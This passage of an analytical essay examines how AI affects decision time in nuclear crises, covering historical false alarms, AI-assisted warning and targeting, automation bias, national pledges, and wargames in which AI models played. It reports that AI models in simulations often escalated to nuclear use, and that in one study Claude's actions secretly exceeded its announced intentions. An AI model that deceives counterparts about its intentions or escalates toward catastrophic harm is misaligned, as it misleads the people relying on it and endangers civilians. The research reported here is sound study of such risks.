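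Gates writes that a military aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the aide rang again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The hour best fits the June alarm, though accounts differ on the date.

The Soviet Union had a false alarm on 26 September 1983, in a year when its leaders seriously feared an American attack. A new satellite system called Oko reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, could not wait for confirmation from ground radars, which would detect missiles only much later in their flight. After about five minutes he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Investigators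 later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

Horowitz probably overstates the danger in writing that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, his superiors would have had to believe his report, and the radars would eventually have shown no missiles. But his superiors would have had only minutes to decide whether to wait for the radars.

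In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warnings against separate sensors before they had to act. Petrov had to rely on his idea of what a real attack would look like, and the political situation strongly affects such judgements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm in one hour out of every 10,000. In a quiet month, the chance of an attack in any hour might be one in ten million, so an alarm would be about a thousand times more likely to be false than real. At the height of a crisis, that chance might be one in a thousand, and the same alarm would be about ten times more likely to be real than false. A sensible officer could dismiss the first alarm and have good reason to believe the second. None of these false alarms occurred during a confrontation like the one over Cuba, so they are weak evidence that people would catch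 a similar error during such a crisis.

### Separating haste from motive

The false alarms come closest to isolating the effect of time, because neither government was trying to start a war. But all the alarms available to study ended safely, since few people would have been left to study one that led to a nuclear war. Historians therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often a warning with only minutes to check it would lead to disaster.

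Leaders in the slower crises had different aims as well as more time. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war, while several governments in 1914 were prepared to accept one. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that leaders with more time can find options and correct mistakes if they want to. It does not show whether an extra week in July 1914 would have prevented war.

Leaders' motives also helped create the time pressure. Austrian ministers set a short deadline because they wanted a war with Serbia, and German planners left themselves no time to negotiate because they had decided to attack Liège at once. Some of the apparent link between haste and war therefore exists because governments willing to fight created the shortage of time. Slower telegrams and trains would not have made such governments want peace, though faster technology would have given them new ways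 to hurry their opponents.

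## How AI changes the time available in a military crisis

A missile fired from Russia today would take about as long to reach the United States as a Soviet missile would have in 1980. AI could change how officers, advisers and a president use the flight time, although it does not change its length. It could also speed up conventional war, which would make them more likely to face a warning of a missile attack.

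### From detection to launch

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) gives a flight time of about 30 minutes for a long-range missile launched from Russian territory and about half that for one launched from a submarine closer to the American coast. If the United States wants to fire back before the warheads land, its officers must detect the attack, assess it, advise the president, get a decision and launch within that time. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has pointed out that the command system favours speed and leaves no room for debate. By some estimates, the system consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), so it has to decide how much AI to put into the new ones.

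Detection is already fast. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, an American satellite detects the heat of a Russian rocket about one minute after launch and immediately alerts several command posts. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI software to combine satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports into a single picture of missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the software should display results within five seconds of receiving the data. That would help a crew trying to shoot missiles down, but saving a few seconds would add little to the minutes a president has to decide.

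AI could save more time in assessment, when officers work out whether the missiles are real, how many there are and where they are going. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to determine whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. A program that detects such readings might have taken only seconds to catch the faulty chip that caused the alarm of June 1980.

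Software cannot make ground radars detect a missile sooner, however, because the missile must first rise above their horizon. AI could also introduce a new kind of error. The Pentagon wants alerts with confidence scores, and a single score can hide a disagreement between sensors. In 1980, officers doubted the warning partly because the displays in different command posts did not match. They would have had less reason to doubt it if software had combined the displays into one precise score.

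The Congressional Research Service estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire back. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear dangers, puts the figure at two or three minutes at best. The time available depends partly on which weapons the president would use. Another NTI publication puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. A 1975 RAND Corporation study, collected by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

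Suppose the president wants the land-based missiles at high altitude before the first warhead arrives. By a rough calculation from these figures, he must decide by the 23rd minute of a 30-minute attack, or by the eighth minute of a 15-minute attack. In the shorter attack, detection takes the first minute, which leaves seven for assessment, advice and decision. If assessment and advice take four minutes, the president has three to decide. Software that cut two minutes from the assessment would give him five.

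Christopher Ford, a former senior American arms control official, sees the most to gain from AI in advising the president. His *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) says the president would probably choose from a limited menu of attacks that planners had already prepared. If the president wanted to spare some targets or add others, staff would have only minutes to work out the consequences. An AI tool might design the new option and estimate the civilian deaths. Ford argues that such a tool should be compared with the help a president would really have, rather than with days of expert discussion.

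AI can give leaders more options in a crisis, but those options take time to read, and somebody has to choose how to present them. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned in June 2025 that the layout and phrasing of a system's output could push leaders towards escalation even if the system recommended nothing. A president facing a handful of missiles would want to know where they will land and what the enemy intends. The researchers note that AI is good at problems governed by physical laws, such as predicting where a missile will land, but much weaker at inferring an enemy's intentions.

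Once the president has decided, a coded order goes out to the missile crews. AI can save little time here, since sending the order is already largely automatic once a person has started it. But Ford expects AI to make cyberattacks on nuclear command systems easier, and expects defenders to use AI to detect them. If the defenders' software wrongly reported such an attack, leaders might believe they were about to lose the ability to retaliate, even though no sensor had detected a missile.

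AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that weapons AI helps to steer are a greater concern. Boost-glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard launch on a rocket, then manoeuvre around sensors and defences. The article argues that they cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This probably overstates the change for a country with warning satellites, which would still detect the rocket at launch. But radars would have less time to confirm the attack and show where it was heading.

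A president can also wait to decide until after the incoming missiles land. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that retaliating later, with whatever forces survive, would give leaders more time to understand events and make them less likely to act on a false alarm. Waiting would gain more time than any software could, provided the president trusts that enough of the force would survive.

### The route through conventional war

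SIPRI's researchers are mainly concerned with AI that has no connection to nuclear weapons. In a conventional war between two nuclear-armed states, one side might use AI to find and strike targets much faster than the other could move or repair them. The slower side would lose radars, airfields and headquarters within hours. Its leaders would not be able to tell whether the enemy would stop there, and they might soon be unable to reach their own nuclear forces.

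States that fear a first strike could adopt launch on warning, so that their missiles leave before anyone can destroy them. Or they could delegate launch authority, giving commanders permission in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Delegation removes the need to rush, because killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. But it also allows more people to start a nuclear war, and commanders might mistake a broken radio link for a sign that the government has been destroyed.

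Governments have reacted to lost time in this way before. A 1968 history by the US bomber and missile command suggested that launch on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarines, which had begun to threaten American missile bases at short range. National Security Archive documents show that the United States wrote launch on warning into its war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. North Korea has gone further with a September 2022 law that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

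There is now good evidence that AI speeds up the choice of targets. Ford cites a report that an operator using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, could approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military said that about 20 intelligence officers once needed about 250 days to identify 200 to 250 targets, and that AI now does this in a week. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker 2026) describes a system meant to be faster still.

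The largest test so far was the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and plan attacks. According to AI Frontiers, they struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. An operator with 45 seconds for each target is less likely to notice bad intelligence, though it killed civilians long before AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar complaint at a hearing in Washington in September.

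Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war shows how fast AI-assisted targeting can be but not how a nuclear-armed government would react to it. Approving a target is only part of an attack. At Maven's rates, an operator could approve 240 targets in three hours instead of eight, but aircraft still have to reach them and the attacker may run out of missiles. AI also doesn't speed up everything an army does. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in some cases early results have fallen short of the hype.

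Fast conventional war is dangerous for nuclear states because the same equipment often serves both conventional and nuclear forces. SIPRI's researchers cite American satellites that warn of both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers, which can fire either type of warhead. Ford describes leaders in such a war as playing two games at once, trying to win the conventional war and trying to keep it conventional. Destroying a command post may be the best move in the first game and a terrible one in the second. Software that ranks targets by their value in battle would put the command post near the top, and a tired officer approving 80 targets an hour may not ask whether it also controls nuclear forces. Ford considers this a greater danger than AI inside the nuclear command system.

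Strikes of this kind have already happened without causing nuclear war. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify a nuclear response, but Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that India attacked infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons in 2025, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons either. However, neither Ukraine nor India was trying to disarm its enemy, and both moved much more slowly than the campaign in Iran.

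The effect of speed also depends on how a state keeps its weapons. The United States and Russia can launch within minutes of a warning. China and India normally store warheads apart from their launchers, according to SIPRI, so a mistaken launch would take them longer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz adds that nuclear war plans already assume the fighting has gone badly, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, a group that includes the most heavily armed states.

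### Automation bias and simulated attacks

People tend to stop checking a machine that is generally reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or one's own judgement. To study it, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a monitoring task and gave some of them an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

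Horowitz cites the American Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003 who trusted the system when it identified friendly aircraft as enemies, and shot them down. His other example, the Air France crash of 2009, fits less well, because the autopilot had switched itself off before the pilots lost control. On targeting, Ford quotes a press account of Maven operators rapidly agreeing with the software, "Accept. Accept. Accept." He points out that an outsider cannot tell whether the operators had stopped thinking or the software was right.

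In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted his warning system partly because it was new. An officer whose system had worked perfectly for ten years would find it harder to doubt, especially if colleagues were waiting for an answer. Telling officers to think critically does not solve this, because checking takes time and the system's main appeal is that it saves time.

Early-warning models also have no recordings of a large nuclear missile attack to learn from. Developers can use records of test flights, space launches and conventional missile attacks to teach a model what a rocket's exhaust looks like, but they have to simulate a nuclear attack. They must guess how many missiles the enemy would fire, from where, in what order and with what decoys, and the model learns those guesses. It may therefore miss an attack that differs from the simulation, or raise a false alarm over a harmless event that resembles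 it.

Testing can solve only part of this problem. Under a standard statistical rule, if a system runs for some number of hours without a false alarm, we can be 95 per cent confident that its hourly false alarm rate is below about three divided by that number. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years. The test would run in peacetime, when rivals are not moving forces or jamming sensors as they would in a crisis, and it would have to start again after each major change to the software. However long it ran, it would not show how often the system misses a real attack. Developers can run millions of simulated attacks in an afternoon, but the results only show how the system handles the attacks they thought of.

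Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, sees another gap in the data. Governments keep many past close calls secret, so a model trained on the public record will have incomplete information about why leaders held back. She also argues that Russian strategists understand deterrence differently from Western ones and make more use of pressure and deliberate ambiguity. A Western system might work as designed and still misclassify a Russian threat as preparation to attack. Her argument is conceptual, and she does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces.

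### Why governments may hold back

Horowitz argues that many of these fears assume that armed forces would act against their own interests, since commanders want reliable equipment and leaders want control over escalation. The American military tests its equipment strictly, and the difficulty of proving that AI is reliable has already slowed its adoption. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a person aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. People make mistakes too, especially when they are tired or angry, so replacing some human work with software could make accidents less likely.

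He also thinks AI could give leaders more time. If software recognises a launch sooner, the people who must respond have longer to think and depend less on quick, intuitive judgements made under pressure. This would matter most to countries near their enemies, where missiles would arrive much sooner than in the United States.

AI Frontiers goes further and argues that no government will let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because using them is always a political act. Elected leaders are usually confident in their own judgement, and voters would punish one who proposed to trust a machine with nuclear war. Dictators are even less willing to share power. Armed forces also have little need for AI in this role. AI helps them find small, moving targets again and again, but most nuclear targets are large, fixed and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals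 from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

Observers disagree about how much priority the Pentagon gives to nuclear uses of AI. Kimball says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continues, such as protecting nuclear command systems from hackers.

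Zatsepina replies to the optimists that the stabilising uses of AI require transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. That is a good objection to schemes in which two governments would rely on the same system, such as AI to verify arms control. It is much weaker against a program that finds faulty sensors, which one country can install on its own. A stronger objection is that a government with better warning might be tempted to depend on it. A president who believes that false alarms have become very rare has less reason to give up launch on warning.

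It is hard to imagine a president letting software order a nuclear strike, but he could make the decision himself and still rely entirely on the information about the attack shown on his screens. By the time a warning reached him, software might have filtered the sensor data, scored the threat and drafted the options.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz suggests that the two sides may each be right at different times. He describes three stages in how people come to trust a technology.

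| Stage | What users believe | Main danger in missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The system is better than it really is | Officers accept a false alarm |
| Trust gap | The system is worse than it really is | Officers ignore a tool that would have exposed a false alarm |
| Calibration | The system is about as good as it really is | Errors remain, but users know where to expect them |

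His example of a trust gap is the Union Army in the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were already reliable, but leading generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew, and the delay probably hurt them on the battlefield. He concedes that a little too much distrust could be useful in missile warning, since officers would keep checking the warnings. He also acknowledges that some technologies skip the early stages and that accidents can set adoption back. Training helps, because his research with Lauren Kahn found that people who knew only a little about AI were the most likely to be overconfident.

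The model assumes that a technology stays the same long enough for people to learn its faults. Soldiers could get used to a repeating rifle over many years. AI developers replace their systems every few months, so a crew that has learned where one version fails may then get another that fails somewhere else. If armed forces update their systems that often, they may repeatedly become overconfident. They could avoid this by leaving the software in nuclear warning systems unchanged for years, but they would then be using old AI systems.

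Horowitz predicts that states with less confidence in their second-strike forces will take more risks with automation because they gain more from speed. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike may accept a higher risk of accidents to respond faster, while one that can wait out an ambiguous warning gains little. He therefore expects automation to tempt North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more than the United States. North Korea's 2022 law fits this prediction, although the "automatic" strike it describes may mean that officers carry out a prepared plan rather than that a computer fires the missiles.

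Russia is harder to explain because it has one of the two largest arsenals in the world but has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also suggests that autocrats may automate because they distrust their own soldiers. Both explanations are plausible, but with three possible causes and only nine nuclear-armed states, almost any pattern would be easy to explain after the fact.

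A better test would follow individual countries over time. China is enlarging its nuclear force, and SIPRI's researchers suggest this is partly because it doubts that a smaller one would survive an American attack. If Horowitz is right, China should become less interested in risky automation as it grows more confident that its force would survive, even if its political system stays the same. The prediction would be weakened if Pakistan and North Korea kept people in charge of every step of warning while the United States automated more of them. Secrecy makes this difficult to observe, but some choices are visible, including uncrewed nuclear weapons, published doctrine and the daily alert status of forces.

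Armed forces could test the three stages by slipping false alarms into exercises and tracking how often officers accept them as the officers gain experience. The acceptance rate should fall over time. If it rose again after each software update, that would confirm the worry about fast-changing models.

### What governments have promised

At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Horowitz therefore counts four of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made such a pledge. The other five are Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. SIPRI's researchers, who also cite a declaration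 from a 2024 summit on military AI, put the number at "just over half" of the nine.

The United States' own commitment is broader than its agreement with China. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president, and section 1638 of the defence law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. The word "informing" extends the review's promise to warning and advice. The Biden-Xi agreement covers only the decision itself, so a government could keep to it while AI assessed the attack, estimated the enemy's intentions and drew up the options.

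Kimball objects that the pledges come with no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account. The pledges do not specify how much time the person must have, whether that person must see the original sensor data, or how many people must agree. In the United States, Russia and France, the leader can decide alone. Accounts of China differ: SIPRI's researchers say a collective body may have to approve, while AI Frontiers says Xi holds the authority as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements to turn the general principle into operational safeguards.

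None of the pledges covers AI in conventional war, where Ford sees the greater danger. He calls the Biden-Xi agreement "low-hanging fruit", because few leaders would want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway. The best-known exception is Perimeter, a Soviet system built to retaliate if an attack cut off the leadership. Ford believes that it would have launched the remaining missiles by itself and that Russia still operates it. Most accounts, according to Horowitz, say that it would have passed launch authority to local commanders, and historians disagree about whether it ever fully entered service. Ford thinks there may be some logic in letting AI direct nuclear strikes once an all-out nuclear war has begun, when the only aim left is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly. He acknowledges that this would contradict the Biden-Xi agreement.

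Scharre and Depp nonetheless call China's agreement "a valuable first step", and it gives other governments a public standard to adopt. But the states that most need to adopt it may be the hardest to persuade. Horowitz expects governments that doubt their second-strike capability to resist such a promise, because automatic retaliation is most valuable to a leader who fears dying in the first attack.

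## What simulated crises show about people and AI models

Researchers have not been able to observe leaders using modern AI in a real nuclear crisis, so they simulate crises and record how people or AI models respond.

### Experienced officials against a rival with AI

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the fictional Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them briefings that differed in one respect. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew that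 Purple had AI but not how much it had or how it was used.

Purple followed a script that grew more violent over three rounds, though the players did not know this. In the first round, each player answered a crisis by choosing three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. In the second, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields with conventional weapons, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After each attack the players chose a military response, and they rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

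Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to how the players managed the first crisis, which parts of Purple's forces they targeted, or how they rated the nuclear risk. It did affect their conventional response in the third round. Players who knew about the AI chose limited strikes, hoping to leave Purple a way out, while those who did not know chose heavier conventional strikes, arguing that these would end the fighting sooner.

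The games could not test whether AI makes crises escalate, because both groups faced a rival with AI, yet CSIS treated the results as evidence against that view. With about 15 players in each group, the games could also have missed a fairly large effect. The one positive result may be due to chance, because CSIS made at least six comparisons. Even if the AI briefing had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one positive result about a quarter of the time. Still, officials who know less about a rival's forces might plausibly hit them harder, and a larger game could test this.

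### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran simulated crises in which all the players were AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. The players led two fictional states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for scarce minerals and a feared first strike.

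On each turn a model chose one of 30 actions. Payne adapted them from the escalation ladder of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who ranked the steps from a mild dispute to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each action but not the number Payne had assigned to it.

| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
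| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of an all-out nuclear attack |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

Before acting, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne measured deception by comparing the announcements with the actions. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions roughly matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the ladder, between 200 and 500, its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time.

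In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear alert. That count may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the threats at 850 and 950 also lie above 450. Strategic threats, at 850 or above, occurred in 76 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that became all-out war through one of the simulation's random accidents, which could push a nuclear action up the ladder.

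No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline within the story, and twelve ended after a fixed 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when there was a deadline. Counting both sides of its game against itself, it reached 450 or higher in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. The median of its highest actions rose from 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with deadlines. In the race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn and wrote in its reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

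However, the deadline games also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the other faced annihilation. In another, defeat would destroy the government and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds of the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced, which suggests that the deadline mattered. But that scenario was not among the nine open-ended games in the tournament, so the comparison is loose.

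*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the effect better with a simpler experiment. Four AI models played 320 games in which each player could attack or do nothing in each round, and the first attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a passive opponent and worst by being passive under attack, while peace was better for both than fighting each other. When the models did not know how many rounds there would be, 65 per cent of games ended in war, compared with all games when they knew there would be exactly ten.

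Game theorists would expect this. In the last round, restraint cannot lead to future cooperation, so each player has a reason to attack. A player who expects an attack in round ten has a reason to attack in round nine, and so on back to the first round. In other versions of the game, adding a third player raised the share of wars to 81 per cent, while letting the two players send each other messages lowered it to 42.5 per cent. Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave in the same way.

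These deadlines limited how many moves a model had left but did not shorten the time it had to think about each one. GPT-5.2 was like a government that believes it is about to lose its last chance to avoid defeat, which is closer to the fear behind preventive war than to the rushed response to a false alarm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a president would act with three minutes to check a warning.

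### How much depends on the game

Older models escalated too. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play out crises among eight fictional nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each crisis lasted 14 simulated days and started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. The models chose from 27 actions. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and some used nuclear weapons. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback, which companies use to make models behave as people want.

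By 2026 several groups had tested GPT-5.2, and their results show how much the set-up matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 invented situations, 76 of them military crises. Jensen also led the CSIS games. The researchers varied which country the model advised, added alarming sentences to some questions, and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. They threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but every model used it in fewer than 2 per cent.

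At the other extreme, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models to win a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds and let each model choose only the last move. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when it was already winning.

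| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A nuclear-armed rival, up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | A nuclear-armed rival, 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or higher in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question at a time, with no score | Used nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers |
| Touchent | An opponent unable to retaliate, and an instruction to win | Launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs |

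Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in another. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games, which is still far from eight out of eight. Alarming language does not seem to explain the rest. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and use rose by only about four percentage points.

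Scoring is a more plausible explanation for the escalation. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in severity was bigger. Five points of territory won the game outright. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. These rules gave players good reason to escalate and almost none to concede. But the scoring was the same in the open-ended games, where GPT-5.2 held back and lost, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Most likely, the scoring made escalation attractive and the deadline removed the option of waiting.

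League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found further signs that goals matter. The two Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, even in a second version where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. The players also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, which might have made restraint easier in the first two versions.

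Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a rival explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They blame training text that contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about how crises calm down. Both explanations could be partly right, since different models also behave differently in the same game. League and Dawson propose a cheap test that would run one version of one model through a single scenario a few hundred times, varying only the goals and how the model chooses its moves.

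### Models compared with people

The 95 per cent rate of nuclear use in Payne's game is hard to interpret because nobody knows what rate people would produce in it. People have reached nuclear war in other wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The outcome shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

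In the most direct comparison, from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and AI models the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent quotes the study's more cautious wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that they changed with the scenario. Jensen and colleagues did not question human experts, so their benchmark does not show whether newer models respond more like people.

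Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, reports a closer match between AI and human behaviour. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually began when one side was about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival was in danger, and it usually stayed limited. Most of these wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay had reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. But he had also given the model doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings, so its agreement with people is weaker evidence than if it had reached the same conclusions unaided.

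Running more games with the same model would measure its habits more precisely but would not show whether people share them. Those habits may not last, because companies have since replaced the models that Payne tested. Neither the benchmark nor Touchent's experiment includes the most capable models of late 2026.

### From a game to a government's decision

Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but human players do not face real destruction in a game either. League and Dawson point out that games give people a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not have.

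No government is known to let an AI model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven states that have pledged some form of human control, including Russia, India and Pakistan, which Horowitz does not count. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*. He is more concerned about models that advise strategists. The US military already uses such models. According to Axios, the military used Claude during its raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

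An AI adviser's inconsistency may matter as much as its aggression. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once could not tell that the answer varied. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised the United States (about 10 per cent). The difference may partly reflect what the models have learned about each country's real policies.

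Two governments could also get different advice from the same model because they use it in different languages. In the version of Touchent's game in which the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When the prompt was in English, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and in 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent did not test Chinese or Russian, the languages that matter most for relations between the largest nuclear powers.

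None of these experiments shows what officials would do with such advice. The players in the CSIS games had no AI adviser, and the models in the other games had nobody to overrule them. A more useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, make the advice too aggressive in some runs, and vary how long they have to decide. Automation bias suggests that more officials would accept bad advice when they had less time. If they rejected it just as often under time pressure, the models' behaviour in Payne's games would be much less worrying.

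## Why states struggle to measure a rival's AI

A government deciding whether to risk a war has to estimate which side would win. Rivals whose estimates are close can usually find terms that both prefer to fighting. Their estimates may move further apart as AI contributes more to each side's strength, because a rival's AI is much harder to measure than its ships or missiles.

### When no bargain satisfies both sides

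Suppose states A and B are quarrelling over a province. A puts its own chance of winning a war at *a*, and B puts A's chance at *b*. Treat the province as worth 1, and let the war cost A an amount *c* and B an amount *d*, measured on the same scale. A expects to gain *a* − *c* by fighting, so it will refuse any smaller share of the province. B expects to keep 1 − *b* − *d*, so it will hand over at most *b* + *d*. No division can satisfy both if A's minimum is larger than B's maximum, which happens when

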